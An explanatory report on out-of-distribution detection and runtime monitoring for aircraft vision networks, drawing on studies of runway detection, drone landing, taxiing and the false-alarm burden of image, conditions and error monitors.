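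Including some unfamiliar images in the detector's training, known as outlier exposure, often improves results considerably. The improvement is most convincing when later unfamiliar images resemble the ones used in training, so someone must again anticipate what kinds of unfamiliar images will appear.

### New weather instead of new objects

The experiments so far replace one subject with another, such as animals with house numbers. When new classes appear, researchers call it a semantic shift. A change that leaves the correct label the same, such as snow on the ground or a lower sun, is a covariate shift. An aircraft flying over one region will encounter covariate shifts every day and new kinds of object much less often, so a high AUROC on new classes is weak evidence that a detector will notice a change in the weather.

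Changes in lighting can disrupt the detectors. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports how well several detectors trained on CIFAR-10 recognised images of house numbers as unfamiliar at different brightness levels. One version of a density-ratio detector had an AUROC of 0.995 at a fifth of the original brightness, 0.947 at the original brightness and only 0.312 at 1.8 times the original, although the digits were equally unfamiliar each time. The paper's own method was steadier, but its AUROC still varied with brightness, from 0.807 to 0.965.

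Feature distances are difficult to use because training a network to recognise aircraft in all conditions teaches it to ignore the conditions. If snow on the ground hardly changes the features, it hardly changes the network's answer either, so the detector doesn't need to flag it. But a white glider in front of a snowfield may produce almost the same features as an empty snowfield. Because those features are familiar, the detector doesn't flag the image, and the network misses the glider.

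A pixel-based score has the opposite fault. It may flag every snowy tile, including the many that the network handles correctly. Neither kind of score measures whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong, which is what the pilot needs to know. The same question arises when the location changes, because a new valley can look quite different without making aircraft any harder to see.

### What can be learned in principle

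Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about the unfamiliar images, because some source could produce only images that the detector accepts. A better score might still fix the failures above, but it would not remove the need for such an assumption.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper that asked which assumptions would be enough. Their learner sees only familiar images in training and is then tested on a mixture in which an unknown share α is unfamiliar. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, the learner's error approaches the lowest achievable error at a rate that holds for every case under consideration. A necessary condition is that, for every α,

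min<sub>h</sub> [ (1 − α) E<sub>in</sub>(h) + α E<sub>out</sub>(h) ] = (1 − α) min<sub>h</sub> E<sub>in</sub>(h) + α min<sub>h</sub> E<sub>out</sub>(h)

where h is a detector and E<sub>in</sub> and E<sub>out</sub> are its errors on familiar and unfamiliar images. In other words, a single detector must be able to do both jobs as well as two specialists could. Accepting everything gives no errors on familiar images and rejecting everything gives none on unfamiliar ones, so the right side is zero. If both sources can produce the same images, every detector is wrong about some of them, and the left side is greater than zero. The condition then fails.

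Fang and colleagues prove that no learning method works for every pair of distributions, even among pairs that do not overlap, if the available detectors have three properties that ordinary neural networks normally have: their complexity is limited, for any given input at least one of them rejects it, and they can accept an unlimited number of inputs.

Pixel space is a finite grid, so a large enough network can in principle learn to detect unfamiliar digital images, provided that the familiar and unfamiliar sets do not overlap. In the basic case, however, the available detectors must include practically every way of dividing the possible images into accepted and rejected ones. There are far too many possible tiles for any real network to come close to this.

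*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a detector can be learned if every unfamiliar image is more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any image within τ of a training image. If the familiar set is also bounded, as it is when pixel values stop at 255, the number of training images needed can be fixed in advance. Separation without a guaranteed gap is not enough, even if the learner can use as much data as each case requires. However, Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results without a gap when the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images varies smoothly.

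The difficulty is then the number of training images needed. If the hanging cow covers 30 × 30 pixels of a single-colour tile and differs from the background by 100 levels, adding it changes the image by 3,000 units, so τ must be below 3,000 to detect it. Moving the forest edge in the earlier example by two pixels changes the image by 3,200 units. A detector strict enough to detect the cow would therefore need a training image within two pixels of almost every possible view. For the frozen area of 10 by 10 kilometres, that is still at least about 10<sup>16</sup> images.

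Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere. Their results support detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but leave open whether it is feasible when the familiar and unfamiliar images are similar. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have convenient properties, such as a clear gap in the features of a suitably trained network. A good embedding could place all views of the same forest close together and the cow far away, which would greatly reduce the number of training images needed. To train one, engineers would have to decide which differences between images matter.

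## How well do monitors recognise unfamiliar images in operation?

An aircraft's camera records many images a second, and someone or something has to act when a detector flags one of them. A component that checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation, and can reject them, is a runtime monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues sort these monitors by what they check:

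- A conditions monitor (ODD monitor) checks whether the flight is within the operational design domain, usually by comparing instrument readings with fixed limits.
- An image monitor (OOD monitor) checks whether the image resembles the training data.
- An error monitor (out-of-model-scope, or OMS, monitor) checks for signs that this particular network is getting this image wrong.

In this scheme, an image monitor may use only the image and the readings that come with it. A method that uses values inside the network counts as an error monitor, because those values can be unusual either when the image is unusual or when the network misreads an ordinary one. Most methods introduced as OOD detectors, such as feature distances, are therefore error monitors.

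The checks can disagree when there is a speck of dirt on the lens. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues tested a network that steers a simulated aircraft along the centreline of a runway. They placed a black square 10 pixels wide at different positions in the camera image. In most positions it hardly affected the steering, but in a few, near the horizon and the front wheel, it made the steering far worse.

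Suppose the listed conditions say nothing about the lens and all the training images came from a clean one. Perfect monitors would then give these answers:

| Image | Within the conditions? | Like the training data? | Network right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt in a harmless position | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dirt near the horizon | Yes | No | No |
| Clean view just after the permitted hours | No | Yes | Yes |
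| Ordinary view that the network misreads | Yes | Yes | No |

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds runways in images from the LARD dataset. After removing images from outside the approach cone, they had 6,410 training images of 22 runways and 1,458 validation images of 5 others. They kept all images of a runway in the same set because a random split would have put nearly identical views in both sets.

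The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including views from outside the cone. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. The usual threshold is 50 per cent.

The conditions monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the limits of the cone. It could not check the weather because the dataset does not record it. The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor used values from the network's last layer. Dario and colleagues collected these values for correct detections in training, grouped them and enclosed each group in a box, and the monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside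 every box.

Each of the three measures is a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
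|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions + image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Conditions + error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image + error | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48 per cent of the network's errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that passed all three checks, only slightly below its 20.2 per cent error rate on all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. The larger combined total is weak evidence for this, because combining monitors that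 reject at random would also catch more errors than using one alone.

The network got about 38 per cent of the images rejected by the error monitor wrong, compared with about 22 per cent for each of the other two monitors. This comparison slightly understates how well the conditions monitor works, because it is meant to reject images from outside the cone even if the network handles them correctly. Images from outside the cone are also more common in this test set than they would be on a normal approach.

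The image monitor's errors are harder to justify. It rejected about 18 per cent of the test images inside the cone, although these were clean pictures from the same source as the training images. Twenty-two runways may be too few to show how much brightness and texture vary from one airport to another.

A second test added brightness, blur, fog or noise to the same images at three levels of severity. The image monitor did much better in this test, as these examples show.

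| Change to the images | Network errors | Images rejected by image monitor | Errors it caught | Images rejected by error monitor | Errors it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Strongest fog | 29% | 95% | 96% | 17% | 27% |
| Strongest brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 34% |
| Strongest defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 21% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
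| Strongest noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 6% |

The image monitor recognised most of the severe changes using only four simple measurements. In fog, it rejected almost every image, although the network was still right about 71 per cent of the time. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare and the system's stated conditions exclude fog. Medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor rejected no more images than it had without the blur.

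The error monitor performed worst under heavy noise, when the network most needed checking. One possible reason is that the monitor examines the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway completely.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. They deliberately kept the monitors simple, and better ones may exist. They also tested the monitors only on synthetic images, so the results do not show how often the monitors would reject images from a real camera.

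### Evidence from flight and taxi tests

The German Aerospace Center has tested monitors in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a drone stood in for an air taxi and used a network to look for people on the landing pad. The permitted conditions were heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. In October 2022 the team made twelve flights at an airfield near Cochstedt, all but the first with mannequins on the ground. On six flights, the team deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

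The flights produced 6,993 images, of which the team labelled a random 587. Over all the labelled images, 74 per cent of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51 per cent of the mannequins. Within the permitted conditions, 96 per cent of its detections were correct and it found 87 per cent of the mannequins, still missing about one in eight. This is good evidence that a few instrument readings can identify conditions in which a network performs badly. But many of the violations were large, so the test is weaker evidence about conditions close to the limits.

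For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape, compared with at least 0.1 on the flights within the permitted conditions. A monitor without an edge measure would have missed the fault. The gap might be smaller over a smooth snowfield, which has few edges even through a clean lens.

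*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022), an earlier study, measured what a monitor adds to the safety of a whole system, in this case a drone that has to land in a city after a failure. A network labels the roads, cars, buildings and vegetation in an image taken from about 50 metres up, and software proposes landing sites. A monitor then checks the sites, and if it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The researchers used 70 images and scored each outcome on a hazard scale from 0 to 1.

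Without a monitor, the chosen sites scored on average 0.50 higher for safety than opening the parachute on the spot. The simplest monitor ran the same network again on a full-resolution view of each site. It caught 82 per cent of the unsafe sites, rejected 10.5 per cent of the safe ones and improved the score by another 0.14. A stricter combination of monitors caught 91 per cent of the unsafe sites but rejected 21 per cent of the safe ones. It improved the score slightly less, by 0.13, and took 36 seconds per image instead of 2.

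On images with motion blur, the simple monitor caught 94 per cent of the unsafe sites but also rejected half of the safe ones, and the improvement fell to 0.03. The value of catching an error therefore depends partly on what the drone does after an alarm.

The designers of an automatic taxiing system gave their image monitor very little authority. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes the system, which uses a network to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that separate estimates from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing can make the aircraft slow down or stop. An autoencoder checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, but the system uses its result only to help the aircraft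 resume taxiing after such an intervention. Cima and colleagues quote the designers' explanation that the autoencoder is "not a trusted component".

Cofer's team tested the arrangement with deliberately bad networks, such as one trained only on morning images and used at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened before the aircraft left the safe area. This works because instruments can measure the aircraft's position without the network. The Swiss aircraft-detection system has no comparable way to locate a glider without its network if the glider carries no transmitter.

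### Counting the alarms

A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 1,800 frames a minute, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise 18 false alarms a minute, or 1,080 an hour. The common threshold that passes 95 per cent of familiar images would give 90 a minute.

Checking tiles separately increases the share of frames with false alarms. A 12-megapixel frame contains about 46 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. If each tile independently has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 37 per cent of frames will contain at least one.

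Most alarms will be false if unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of these and falsely flags 1 per cent of the rest. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is then real, so a pilot will soon learn to ignore them.

Limiting false alarms to one per ten hours of flight would require a rate of about one in a million frames. Demonstrating this rate with 95 per cent confidence would take over three million independent test frames with no false alarms. Consecutive video frames would not qualify, because they are far from independent.

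### What filtering over time can repair

The usual remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a million, so requiring three would reduce the 1,080 false alarms an hour to about one every nine hours. It would delay a real alarm by less than a tenth of a second.

But suppose the false alarms come from unusual patches of ground, each in view for two seconds. The rate per frame is still 1 per cent, but the alarms now arrive in 18 runs an hour, each 60 frames long, and the rule removes none of them. Waiting for more than 60 alarms in a row would remove them, but it would also remove any real alarm that lasts less than two seconds. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 60 metres a second each would come 240 metres closer during a two-second wait.

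The network's own errors can also persist over consecutive frames, because a difficult or unfamiliar situation usually lasts for many frames. Cima and colleagues contrast these runs of errors with isolated failures, in which one exact arrangement of pixels causes an error and the next frame differs enough for the network to give a good answer.

Tracking software can bridge isolated failures by using earlier detections to predict where an object should be. The Kalman filter, a common method, combines each prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. The standard analysis assumes that measurement errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated from frame to frame. Averaging over time does not remove an error that has the same direction in every frame.

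The taxiing network of He and colleagues had a high success rate from about 9 in the morning until 1 in the afternoon, after which the rate fell sharply. The likely cause was the shadow of the aircraft's wing, which now lay across the runway. The shadow stayed in view as the aircraft moved, so a filter would have received one misleading image after another.

Cima and colleagues recommend correcting the training data to reduce such errors, and measuring performance separately in different parts of the operating space. Separate measurements can reveal that the network fails in the afternoon, but only if someone divides the test data by time of day.

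### Unfamiliar images or wrong answers?

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should try to detect. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that it should aim to catch a network's wrong answers, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute. Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and 38 per cent. Each answer was still clearly right or wrong, but no step marked the point where the pictures stopped belonging to the original distribution.

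They then asked how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They simulated one using their knowledge of which images were familiar, and tested it in 54 combinations of networks and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network had made those errors on familiar images. When the images were altered by blur or brightness, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

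The shortfall could be much larger in flight. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar images and on every image of a new object. A perfect OOD detector would catch 95 per cent of the errors if half of all images showed new objects, but only 17 per cent if one in a hundred did.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors only by whether they reject wrong predictions. It notes that a network usually gets some of its own training images wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving these images out when building a monitor raised the share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

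Li and colleagues, who showed that a network's features may not distinguish dogs from cats, accept that detecting unfamiliar images can be a sensible goal. But they argue that the usual methods, such as relying on a network's confidence, measure something other than unfamiliarity. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

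A network is always wrong about an object it has no label for, so accepting each of those images was also a failure to predict an error.

Li and colleagues add that engineers should decide whether they want a network to flag a change in conditions or keep working despite it. After a light dusting of snow, for example, a network that still finds aircraft is more useful than one that raises an alarm. Training a network to give low confidence on unusual images reduced its accuracy by over 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered conditions.

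The case for checking whether images are familiar is that the statistical guarantee on a network's error rate covers only inputs from the distribution on which the developers tested it. An error monitor has the same limitation, because its success rate is also measured on test images. In the runway experiment, the error monitor caught 20 per cent of the errors on clean images but only 6 per cent under heavy noise, so someone who knew only the first figure would have trusted it too much. The image monitor rejected all the noisy images.

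So engineers can use familiarity to judge whether their test results apply, and error prediction to judge whether to trust a particular answer. Guérin and colleagues propose grading the whole system by the errors it lets through, which makes sense if the test includes unfamiliar images, as they also recommend. EASA's guidance, as Torens and colleagues quote it, covers both kinds of check. Inputs should stay within the specified ranges and distributions, and outputs within specified limits of performance and confidence.

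### What a safe response requires

An alarm improves safety only if the aircraft can do something safer than carry on. In a common design, the monitor triggers a switch that hands control to a simpler backup system. The backup must work without the information that the monitor rejected, and the alarm must come early enough for the backup to act.

A taxiing aircraft can brake, but Cima and colleagues note that stopping on a runway may be dangerous. Cofer's system therefore has an intermediate response, which is to slow down. This shortens the stopping distance and avoids some unnecessary stops by giving the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

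The designers also have to decide what happens when the alarm ends. If the network stays off, one false alarm disables it for the rest of the flight. If it comes back on at once, control may switch back and forth rapidly. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before the limit, so that a pilot has time to prepare. In their design, the pilot always sees the camera image and a count of the frames rejected in the last 30 seconds. They had not connected the monitors to the autopilot, so their flights did not test an automatic response.

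Cima and colleagues classify what happens if the Swiss system stops detecting aircraft:

| Who relies on the system | Failure with a warning | Failure without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Minor | Major, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat |
| Autonomous flight computer | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous, or catastrophic if another aircraft is a threat |

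A warning makes every case less severe, but it helps most when a pilot can look out of the window and take over. The classification assumes that the pilot has stayed alert despite having the system, and frequent false alarms would make the pilot less likely to respond to a real one.

An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to look for other aircraft after an alarm. It could climb, turn or land, but any of these might bring it closer to an aircraft it can no longer detect, so it would need a second way of finding other aircraft, such as radar. Cima and colleagues warn that a monitor able to recognise every dangerous situation might have to be as complex as the network it checks. In that case, they argue, engineers would probably do better to put the effort into the network itself.
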